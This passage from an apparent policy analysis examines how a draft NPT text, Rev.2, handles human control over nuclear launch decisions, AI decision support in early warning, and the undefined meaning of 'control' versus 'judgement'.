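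Governments could also offer partial evidence by publishing who must approve a launch, explaining in general terms how data from separate sensors reaches the decision-maker, or letting cleared legislators examine the system. This might build some confidence in authorisation and a little in independent checking, but a hostile state could dismiss all of it as staged. Rev.2 did not require any of these steps.

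The missing definition is a more practical weakness. States that have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade still disagree on what control involves. Bruun and colleagues report that most of them supported the term "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025, because control and judgment serve different purposes, but they were divided over whether existing law already requires it. India and Israel asked whether it would apply at every stage, from design to use.

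In Rev.2 Viet paired control with "involvement" instead of "judgement". An officer can be involved just by pressing a button, without weighing anything as judgement requires. "Judgement" would have brought the paragraph closer to independent checking, and Russia had used the word in its report. Supporters can fairly say that waiting for a definition would have meant having no text, and that the proposed talks could have worked on a definition.

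Because the text named AI, delegates could have raised decision support, meaning software that interprets warnings or suggests responses. But the text no longer mentioned command and control, so the nuclear-weapon States could have argued that warning software was outside the agreed topic.

The text would not have bound India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. The gap is smaller for authorisation because, by Jensen and colleagues' count, seven nuclear-armed states have made some promise of human control, including India and Pakistan but not Israel or North Korea. Diplomats could have shown the four a common NPT text, though states that reject the treaty have little reason to copy its language.

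### Whether AI could give leaders more time

Some opponents of restrictions argue that AI could make nuclear war less likely. Better software might avoid mistaking reflected sunlight for a missile launch, or detect a real launch sooner and give a leader a few more minutes to decide. The illustration supports the point about false alarms, since cutting them tenfold raised the chance that an alarm was real from 1 to 9 per cent. Refusing such an improvement on principle would be hard to defend.

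This is a good argument against excluding AI, but not against Rev.2. Under Rev.2, every state could have kept using AI in warning, and the parties would have neither endorsed nor discouraged that use.

Earlier detection also does not guarantee more time to think. A leader could use the extra minutes to wait for data from a radar that works independently of the satellites. In the illustration, this helped far more than cutting false alarms. But a military could also use the minutes to make it more practical to launch before the enemy's missiles land, and plan to do so. Neither the software nor a promise that a person makes the final decision would determine how the time is used.

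The lower alert levels and longer decision times suggested in paragraph 58 of Rev.2 dealt with the problem more directly. They would help against any false alarm, whether AI, older software or a human operator caused it.
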